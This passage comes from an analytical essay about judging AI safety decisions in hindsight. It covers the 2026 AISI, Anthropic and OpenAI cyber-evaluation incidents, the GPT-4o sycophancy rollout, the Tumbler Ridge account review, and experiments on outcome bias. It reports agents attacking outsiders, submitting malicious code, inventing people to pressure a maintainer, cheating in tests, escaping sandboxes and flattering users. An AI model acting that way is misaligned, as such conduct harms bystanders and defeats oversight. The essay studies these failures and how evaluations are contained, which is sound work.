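Even so, the rate gives a rough idea of how much luck was involved. Suppose that a careless tester leaves the connection open and that each run has a one in 23,501 chance of hurting an outsider. After 1,000 runs, the chance that anyone has been hurt is about 4%. After 5,000 it is about 19%. Of 100 testers who each made this mistake for 1,000 runs, roughly 96 would have a clean record and would probably think their procedures were fine. (The true odds were worse for runs with an open connection, because the 141,006 may include many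 without one. The runs weren't independent either, since four of the six used the same scenario.)

The connection was open in at least one test in January, and no one is known to have objected until July. A customer who wanted to judge Irregular fairly would ask how often it had checked its connections, including in months with no reported problems.

Luck also affected which developers' incidents became known. Anthropic discovered its incidents by searching its records, and published them nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. A developer that had used the same faulty tests but never checked its records would look safer today. Anthropic encouraged other companies to search theirs, but they have less reason to do so if the public judges a reported incident more harshly than one nobody looked for.

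The incidents also bear on how to judge another group of reviewers, the Anthropic staff who tested the models' alignment before release. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. In September, it withdrew much of this assessment. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger hints that the environment was real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now said that its models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased toward interpretations of the evidence that let them continue.

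Anthropic said that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Its staff had reported milder forms of both faults in earlier safety documents, but they had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. Before July they had little reason to build that odd combination, so this looks like an honest miss. The company has since built such a test, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30% of the time. A reviewer who left the test out now would have a much weaker excuse.

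### AISI's deliberate choice

On 25 July AISI began a routine exercise comparing a new simulated network with one it already used. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It also switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking requests.

In ten of the runs, agents took actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions.

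| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

This is about one run in 12, compared with one in 23,501 in Anthropic's review. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but a tester who had seen thousands of uneventful runs elsewhere would have badly underestimated the danger here.

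In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quoted the agent's reasoning that the site hosting the project was probably "genuinely real". The agent still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

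AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that the margin had been narrow in several cases and that human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, had prevented harm. If the maintainer had been tired that day, AISI's decision to open the connection would have been no better or worse, but newspapers would have treated it very differently.

AISI said that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour and that nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet. It also said that in a number of runs a faulty prompt had made the task look impossible by permitted means, though agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were sound. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that it did not revisit that judgement "quickly enough" as the models improved.

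AISI also wrote that this was exactly the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover, and that it had found it "in a controlled evaluation". Calling the evaluation controlled is generous, because the agents' unsanctioned activity went on for three days and AISI noticed it only through its general security monitoring, although it then acted quickly.

Both developers pointed to AISI's set-up. In a statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, Anthropic said the prompts "did not impose any specific restrictions on how the internet should be used". OpenAI said the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not restrict their use of the internet.

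Later work suggests that the model deserves a good part of the blame. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI researchers rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models. A clearer prompt would have been sensible but might not have been enough.

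### What AISI could have changed in four days

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July, Tuesday | OpenAI discloses that its agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test. AISI publishes a post on cheating in its own tests. |
| 23 July, Thursday | Anthropic begins searching its records and stops its hacking tests. |
| 25 July, Saturday | AISI's exercise starts, and the unsanctioned activity begins. |
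| 28 July, Tuesday | AISI detects the activity and stops the exercise. |
| 30 July, Thursday | Anthropic publishes its findings. |
| 4 August, Tuesday | AISI and OpenAI publish theirs. |

AISI had three full working days between OpenAI's disclosure and the start of the exercise, and could not have rebuilt its test systems in that time. The first phase of the rebuilding involved several teams and took until about the end of September.

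AISI could have made smaller changes. It could have postponed the exercise for a week, or loaded the agents' tools in advance and closed the connection. It could also have run a few tests and read the transcripts before starting the rest, or asked someone to watch over the weekend. The exercise was partly a trial of a new test network, and AISI doesn't mention any model release that depended on it, so a short delay would probably have done little harm.

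AISI has some good defences. OpenAI's agents had used previously unknown software flaws to break out of a sealed environment, and the natural lesson was to check that such environments were secure. AISI had chosen to leave its connection open, so a busy manager could have thought the news was about a different problem. AISI also says that such settings were common practice and that it had never before seen agents try to manipulate real people. Anthropic had stopped its own tests by 23 July, but only after finding suspicious transcripts, and it announced nothing until a week later, so AISI had no public example to follow.

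The first defence is weaker than it looks. The disturbing news on 21 July was that agents would attack an uninvolved company to pass a hacking test. If they would break out of a restricted environment to do that, giving them open access was hardly safer. GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI ran 35 times, had played a part in the Hugging Face attack, although AISI may not have known this by 25 July.

AISI's own practice counts against it more. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to build them and thought them worth the trouble. Yet it left them out of the tests in which it asked agents to hack.

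AISI's researchers had also been finding warning signs for months. According to the list of posts on AISI's website, they published a benchmark in March that tests whether agents can escape their test environments. In April they reported that an agent in one of AISI's own environments had identified the organisation running it and one of the operators, despite countermeasures. The post of 21 July reported cheating in all of AISI's cyber capability evaluations.

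These findings concerned snooping and cheating, which are quite different from deceiving strangers. Before 21 July, keeping the connection open was a debatable choice that many competent testers would have made. From that date, a competent tester would have seen a real risk of an attack on some outsider, even without being able to guess its form, and would probably have postponed the exercise or closed the connection. But organisations rarely change a standing policy in three working days, and the people who start a scheduled run may not set the rules on internet access. The criticism that AISI did not act "quickly enough" is about right, though many well-run organisations would have been slow in the same way.

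### Corrections and lost realism

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. It promised three changes: tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions, and redesigned tests, including checks that each task can be solved by permitted means. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reported that the institute had made these changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluations that week.

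Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded its manual checks and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and staff to investigate Anthropic's incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

Most of these changes are sensible. Live monitoring protects outsiders and interferes little with the test. Checking that a task is solvable makes the test better. AISI still allows internet access but now requires staff to justify it each time. All of these changes would have been worth making even if every agent had behaved perfectly in July.

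The two-month pause is harder to assess. AISI knew that its set-up was unsafe, so it had to stop. But the pause left the public without test results, and nobody would have blamed AISI for a dangerous ability that went unmeasured in August. A reviewer who mainly feared blame would have been tempted to extend the pause. AISI resumed testing and used what it had learned. In late September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this general kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

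Defensive practice means protecting the professional from blame at the expense of the people at risk. A reviewer who worked this way could cut off the internet in every test, leave the developer's filters on and report the lower scores that resulted. The reviewer would never have to apologise to a software maintainer, but the scores would understate the danger, because real attackers look things up and download tools. Irregular has an interest in defending internet access in tests, but it is right to argue that scenarios without it lose fidelity, which defeats the purpose of testing for misuse.

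Even careful limits make tests somewhat less realistic, because tests of how agents treat other people now have to use invented people. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. In a replica they are simulated, so an attack there is harder to interpret. The researchers recommend still counting it as important evidence of an alignment failure. Anthropic had the same difficulty when its newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The July runs showed how agents behaved towards real strangers, and no responsible tester can deliberately collect that evidence again.

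Controlled access is a reasonable compromise. In November, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for organisations that run this kind of test. It recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its access, limiting its permissions and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. A tester who ignores this advice in 2027 will be easier to blame than AISI was in July 2026, before the advice existed.

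Commentators were kind to AISI. The security expert Bruce Schneier praised its work and criticized only the developers, saying that "OpenAI screwed up really badly" (Schneier on Security, *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) called the institute "highly effective" more than three months after the incident. The programmer Willison (2026) said the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures were "turning into something of a pattern". The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thought that two cases didn't make a pattern, but that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". AISI would probably have had a harsher reception if the malicious code had gone through.

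AISI's more lasting problem may be access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. OpenAI's promised review covers how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before they test its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. Both steps are easy to defend after July, but they also give developers more say over how hard outsiders can test their models. Outsiders will have trouble telling whether a company that refuses a reviewer an open internet connection is protecting the public or avoiding an embarrassing result.

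## Two judgement calls inside OpenAI: the GPT-4o update and the Tumbler Ridge account

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT although some of its testers thought something was off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered people too much. Two months later, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in Canada over violent content and considered telling the police, but decided against it. In February 2026, that user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge.

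In both cases, someone at OpenAI had a concern in time to act on it. That makes the decisions easier to criticise than METR's June statement, but doesn't by itself make them careless. Staff at a large company raise many concerns about harms that never happen, and journalists rarely investigate those.

### The update that "felt" off

The April update changed GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used by default. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in The New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers built many versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these versions by giving them to some of its users and comparing the reactions. The winner was a version called HH. According to four employees, users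 preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Before each launch, experienced staff also talk to the new model to see how it behaves in practice, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". A week after the release, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its automated tests had generally looked good and trial users had seemed to like the model. Some expert testers, however, had indicated that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It chose to launch, which it described in the post as "the wrong call".

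Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but neither account names the person who made the final decision.

The accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, a model's excessive flattery and agreement, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH tried too hard to prolong conversations and was far too effusive in its approval of users. Three employees said that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

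Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing. Both also date from after the failure, when the company had a reason to remember the warning as vague and its employees had a reason to remember it as clear. The Slack messages would probably show how clear the warning was, but they aren't public.

### How often such doubts are wrong

A manager who hears that a model feels slightly off needs to know how often that feeling has been right. Suppose testers examine 100 updates, 10 of which have a serious hidden fault, and sense something wrong with 8 of those 10. If they also doubt 5 of the 90 sound updates, 8 of their 13 doubts are right, or 62%. If they doubt 45 of the sound updates, only 8 of their 53 doubts are right, or 15%.

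Neither OpenAI's post-mortem nor the Times investigation gives a count of earlier doubts that proved unfounded. Any such count may have been too small to be useful, since OpenAI says it had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If testers had doubted five updates and been wrong every time, the true share of justified doubts could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

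Even if only a low share of the testers' doubts were likely to be right, OpenAI could have postponed the launch for a week and asked them to be more specific. If 15% of doubts are right and a week is enough to find the fault, the delay is worthwhile whenever a bad release would be at least about seven times as harmful as waiting. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a bad release probably would have been that harmful.

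The user trial that outweighed the testers' concerns was also weaker evidence than it looked. People tend to like flattery, so a flattering model and a better model could both do well in it. OpenAI had just added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and it used the same kind of rating in the trial. The people running the launch could therefore have seen in April that the good result was hardly evidence against a complaint that the model was too flattering.

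The clearest fault came earlier still, when OpenAI chose launch checks that included no test for sycophancy. Its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Whoever chose the launch checks is responsible for that gap, and the testers deserve some credit for noticing the problem without a test.

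The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the testers' vibe checks. The missing test seems worse, because a decent one would have spared OpenAI from choosing between the testers' impressions and the metrics. Overruling the testers would have been defensible if OpenAI had had such a test and a long record of testers raising baseless doubts. It had neither, so the launch looks somewhat careless even to someone who doesn't know how users reacted.

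### Harm from other versions

The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Most of this harm has little to do with the decision to launch HH, because HH was available for about five days and the crises the reporters describe ran through the spring and summer.

After the failed launch, OpenAI made GG, a version from March, the default again because it didn't want to lose the model's gains in maths, science and coding. This choice is harder to excuse than the launch because the company knew about the flaw by then. The chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote after the launch that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and those included GG.

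People disagree about how much anyone should have expected serious harm. OpenAI wrote that it had not focused primarily on people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that it had seen less of this a year earlier. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at the company, told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." In 2020 she had tested how an earlier model handled questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Her warning was about chatbots in general, so nobody could have inferred from it that HH was worse than the version before it. But it was a good reason to take excessive validation seriously as a safety problem, not just a matter of style.

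### The new weight for testers' doubts

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would act on "qualitative signals" of these faults even when user trials looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback.

The sycophancy tests need no further justification. Giving hunches more weight is harder to assess, because OpenAI justified it with a single case in which the hunch was right. If the company recorded every such hunch and its outcome, it could learn over time how much weight hunches deserve.

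The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and a memo linked from his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A tester who objects to a popular model is also opposing a target like that. Some employees spoke to the Times anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

### What OpenAI saw of the Tumbler Ridge account

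On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed two members of her family at home, then shot dead five children and a teacher at a secondary school before killing herself. Sixteen days later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI to explain how the company had handled her account. An automated system had detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

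Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) adds that OpenAI had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities" and considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated telling the police after the user described gun violence in chats over several days. A lawsuit claims that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*.

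More of the chats became public on 8 December 2026, when a court unsealed a complaint by a victim's husband. No court has tested the complaint's allegations. McIntyre (2026), in *Unsealed court documents reveal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT*, traces the chats from December 2024, when the user asked for stories about torturing and killing fictional characters. By May 2025 she was discussing a hypothetical attack on an Edmonton shopping mall and asking about the mall's security. ChatGPT at first refused and said it was ending the conversation, but produced 67 more replies when she pressed it. Days later she described a plan to attack a Calgary office complex with a rifle and a van full of explosives.

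The May chats came before the ban, but it isn't publicly known whether the reviewers read them, which matters more than anything else in judging the review. Plenty of people write violent fiction, so reviewers could reasonably have stopped at a ban if they had seen only stories. But the Calgary plan included a named target and a method, and only the date was missing.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It said that ChatGPT had refused the user's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures help to defend ChatGPT's conduct but make the review harder to defend, since hundreds of refusals would be a pattern worth a reviewer's attention. The summary doesn't show how many of the refusals came before June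 2025.

### Reviewers, decision-makers and the threshold

If the complaint is right about the two recommendations, the staff who made them did their job, and the blame falls on whoever turned them down. If nobody recommended a referral, judging the reviewers depends on what they read and how long they had. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns of behaviour over time, but it describes the company's practice in April 2026, ten months after the ban. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content. A reviewer who skimmed a long history because hundreds more were waiting would share the fault with the managers who set staffing levels.

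OpenAI has not publicly identified who made the final decision. If the Journal's account is right, that person knew, or could easily have found out, that colleagues took the danger seriously. Some kind of attack was therefore foreseeable in the sense used here, because competent people with the same file treated it as a real risk. But a real risk isn't always enough to justify calling the police, and a long debate may only mean that the case was close.

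As with the GPT-4o testers, judging the decision requires knowing how often staff had similar worries and no harm followed, and OpenAI has not published a figure. If staff debated 500 accounts that year and only this user went on to kill, the decision was probably an ordinary one that ended terribly, but it looks much worse if they debated only five.

The threshold deserves more of the blame. Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, from a law firm that has sued OpenAI over another death, quotes the company's policy as requiring "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others." A reviewer who saw no sign of an attack in the coming days may have applied that rule correctly. The eight months that passed before the shooting don't prove this, since treating them as proof would also be judging by the outcome. The rule suits an emergency, such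 as a user writing that he is loading a gun, but fits badly when someone returns to the idea of killing people for months without setting a date.

The ban made this worse. It closed the account through which OpenAI could observe the user, and the company did not report her to anyone who might have intervened. She then used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. The company already had a system for catching banned users who return, so it knew that some do. Whoever decided that a ban was enough for a potentially violent person should have thought more about what the user would do next.

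OpenAI had started to loosen the threshold before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that the company had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago". Under the revised criteria, OpenAI could consider a user dangerous even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account "if it were discovered today".

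That last claim is less informative than it sounds, because everyone at OpenAI knew by then how the case had ended. A blinded review would be more convincing. OpenAI could disguise the June file, mix it with similar ones and see how many reviewers who haven't been told the outcome pick it out.

The earlier date also raises the question of whether anyone applied the relaxed criteria to accounts OpenAI had recently banned for violence, which O'Leary's letter didn't address. If the new rule really covered this account, such a check might have brought it to police attention before February. That looks like an omission, though the check is easier to think of now than it would have been in 2025.

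### The public reaction

Canadian ministers met OpenAI representatives in Ottawa two weeks after the shooting and later called the meeting "disappointing", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. Provincial officials also objected to OpenAI's failure to mention the flagged chats at a meeting with them the day after the shooting. Altman eventually apologised to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

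By December, OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting. The province filed one of them, which centres on a duty to warn that no court had ever applied to an AI company, according to Sharma (2026) in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the suits, arguing that it did not have the same duty as a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. This argument is compatible with Altman's apology, because a company can be wrong not to call the police even if it has no legal duty to do so.

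The public was angry at the company and its chief executive, and the coverage did not name the reviewers. That spared people who may have argued for a referral, but OpenAI also tried to keep the evidence private. British Columbia's attorney general said the company had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI then opposed unsealing it in court. A judge ordered the release of the records with most redactions removed (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*).

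OpenAI asked the public to accept that its staff had made a reasonable judgement, but it withheld the chat logs they had reviewed. There are decent reasons for keeping such logs confidential, including the privacy of other people mentioned in them. But people who drew a harsher conclusion from the shooting were using the information available to them.

### More referrals, and an unknown number of false alarms

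OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so the size of the increase, if there was one, is unknown. OpenAI does publish how many emergency requests for user data it receives from governments, which rose from 10 in the second half of 2025 to 28 in the first half of 2026. But these are requests that officials made to OpenAI, so they don't show whether its own referrals increased.

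OpenAI also did not say how many referrals led to arrests or turned out to be mistaken. It wrote that they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports. One was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody, and a court banned him from approaching the boy after his release. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life or led to a man being jailed over an incomplete record of his conversation.

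Before it changed course, OpenAI had warned, in a statement that Edelson PC quotes, that frequent referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced. This concern about false alarms is fair, though it sounded like an excuse after the shooting. At 200 a quarter, OpenAI makes about 800 referrals a year. If one in 50 concerns somebody who would otherwise have attacked, police have a chance to stop 16 attacks and investigate 784 other people. If the share is one in 1,000, they may investigate all 800 without preventing anything. People who expect a visit from the police may also stop confiding violent thoughts to ChatGPT, leaving OpenAI with fewer warnings.

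The looser rule is still probably an improvement, since someone can be dangerous without naming a date for an attack. But the incentives now favour referring too much. Missing one attacker brought OpenAI 41 lawsuits, and no unnecessary referral is known to have harmed it comparably. A reviewer who is unsure about a case can pass it to the police and leave the user to bear the consequences, which would be defensive practice even if the reviewer sincerely saw it as caution.

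OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo observes that the company has not committed to including the number of bans or a breakdown of referrals by country. The most useful additions would be follow-up on each referral and a sample of the debated cases that staff decided not to refer.

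## Experiments in which only the outcome differs

Psychologists can test experimentally whether an outcome changes how people judge a decision. They describe the decision, give some readers a good ending and others a bad one, and compare the two groups' ratings. If the descriptions are otherwise identical, the ending must have caused any difference. Nobody can rerun the Hugging Face break-in with a harmless ending to see whether people would have judged METR or OpenAI's on-call staff differently.

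People, including professionals, rate identical decisions differently depending on how they turn out. It is less certain how large this effect is, whether it is always a mistake, and what reduces it.

### Fischhoff's hindsight experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that made hindsight bias a research subject. Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of events they were unlikely to know about. One was the war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were fighting in mountains that suited them, and the older British commanders were used to the plains.

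One group of students read only this account and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups each read it with an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the real one. Three of the four sentences were false.

Students who were not told the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. For a Gurkha victory, the average rose from 21.3% to 38.4%. In all 24 comparisons Fischhoff made across four events, students rated an outcome as more likely when they were told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Unlikely outcomes gained the most when measured in odds. For example, one outcome in an account of a near-riot in Atlanta rose from 11.2% to 30.6%. This puts AI safety reviewers at a disadvantage, because they mostly deal with failures that looked unlikely beforehand.

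The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the importance of the fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp setbacks at 4.28 on a seven-point scale when they read no ending, and at 5.78 when they read that the British had won. After an AI incident, a tester's passing remark can seem more important in the same way.

As Fischhoff acknowledged, a higher estimate isn't always an error, because people sometimes learn from outcomes. Learning is a harder explanation to defend for his other two experiments. In one, 80 students read an ending but had to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher. In the other, 94 students guessed how students at other universities, who had not known the ending, had answered. Those who knew the ending guessed 8.7 points higher for the reported outcome than those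 who didn't.

A critic who asks whether a competent reviewer would have foreseen a failure is doing something very close to guessing what uninformed people thought. The critic is likely to assume that this imagined reviewer would have known some of what the critic learned only after the failure.

Knowing the outcome can also distort people's memory of their own predictions. Fischhoff describes a further study in which people predicted events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. They later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The OpenAI employees who recalled a clear warning about the GPT-4o update could therefore have honestly remembered it as clearer than it was.

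FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues, had 890 participants and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no reliable difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12 standard deviations. The other failure has a similar title and reports its result in almost the same words, so the two may describe the same data.

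Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) reviewed 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* and put the overall effect at a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. Hindsight bias is probably real, but it varies a lot with the task, and it would be lazy to dismiss a critic just by naming it.

### Baron and Hershey's five studies

To keep hindsight bias out of their results, Baron and Hershey gave their subjects the probabilities and told them that the decider had known no more than they did.

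In the first study, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions, including the bypass operation with an 8% risk of death. The scale ran from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The students were told to rate the thinking behind the decision. When the doctor chose to operate, the decision scored 0.85 if the patient lived and −0.05 if he died. When the patient made the choice himself, the scores were 1.00 and 0.75.

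The next three studies varied the cases and the questions. The table gives the average difference between good and bad outcomes, and also shows it as a share of the whole scale to make the studies easier to compare.

| Study | Subjects | What they rated | Average difference | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions (−3 to 3) | 0.70 | 12% |
| 2 | 41 | Doctors' decisions to operate (−30 to 30) | 4.97 | 8% |
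| 2 | 41 | Patients' decisions to have surgery (−30 to 30) | 4.15 | 7% |
| 2 | 41 | Decisions about a cancer test (−30 to 30) | 3.50 | 6% |
| 3 | 40 | Choices between sums of money and gambles (−30 to 30) | 9.91 | 17% |
| 4 | 29 | Doctors' decisions (−30 to 30) | 2.90 | 5% |
| 4 | 25 | Doctors' future competence (0 to 100) | 3.41 | 3% |

These shifts are modest. A score of −0.05 means operating and not operating were about equally good, so the average student did not condemn the doctor whose patient died. In the first study, students gave both versions of a case the same rating 46% of the time. But a shift of this size could matter in a close case, where a reviewer's reputation depends on whether the decision is rated slightly good or slightly bad.

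The gambles in the third study were simpler than the medical cases. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. The gamble was worth $240 on average, so taking it was reasonable for anyone who could bear the risk. Subjects rated the man 7.5 if he gambled and won and −6.5 if he gambled and lost.

Most of the subjects who were asked, and answered, thought outcomes shouldn't count. In the first study, Baron and Hershey asked the last eight subjects whether they should have considered the outcome. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven still rated decisions higher after good outcomes. Four of the eight also believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated the successful decisions higher.

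In the fourth study, 29 of 33 subjects said the outcome should have no bearing on the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey analysed only those 29 subjects' ratings and still found the bias. It also affected predictions of the doctor's future competence, even among subjects who thought the outcome was irrelevant to those predictions. A company that drops an outside tester after one unlucky incident may be showing the same bias in predicting the tester's future competence.

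The fifth study set the outcome against good reasoning. Each of 111 students read about a classmate who drew cards for them both, and each red card won them $20 apiece. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown proportion of red cards. The classmate drew once from each deck and either won both times or lost both times. The students then said whether they would let the classmate choose again.

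For some students, the classmate had started with the mystery deck. A red card from that deck suggests that it contains many red cards, which is a reason to stay with it. A classmate who won and then switched had therefore ignored a useful clue, while one who lost and then switched had acted sensibly. If the students had considered this, they would have trusted the losing classmate more.

The students did the opposite. After a mystery-deck start, 13 became more willing to let a winner choose for them and 1 became less willing. For a loser, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. About half of these students didn't change their minds. The students had a valid basis for judging the decisions, but those who changed their minds mostly went by the result.

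### The 2023 replication

The first study had only twenty students, and they rated both versions of every case, which may have encouraged some to be consistent. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery part of that study with 692 people recruited online, following plans registered in advance. Each participant saw only one version, as most people do in real life.

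Ratings of the doctor's decision averaged 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. Ratings of the patient's decision averaged 1.76 and 0.90, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations. Both effects are large by the usual standards of psychology. In the original study, the differences for the same cases were 0.53 and 0.21, though Aiyer and colleagues warn that figures from such different designs aren't strictly comparable.

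Even after the patient's death, the average rating stayed on the positive side of the scale. Ratings varied much more after failure than after success, which suggests that some participants became much harsher while others barely changed their judgement. An organisation that has just had an incident may therefore face a divided public more than a uniformly hostile one.

Participants in the replication differed from those in the original on whether outcomes should count. Only 44 said that outcomes probably or definitely should not, and most of the rest thought they should. Those 44 still rated successful decisions 0.64 standard deviations higher, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. Before rating the decision, participants had to answer a question about whether the operation had succeeded. Aiyer and colleagues concede that this may have drawn attention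 to the outcome or hinted that it mattered.

The researchers asked participants how responsible the doctor was for choosing the operation, not how much he was to blame. They expected higher ratings after a failure, but the ratings were 6.01 out of 7 after success and 5.51 after failure. People may hear "responsible" as partly a compliment when things go well. The experiment shows that participants thought less of the doctor's decision when the patient died, but it can't show that they blamed him more.

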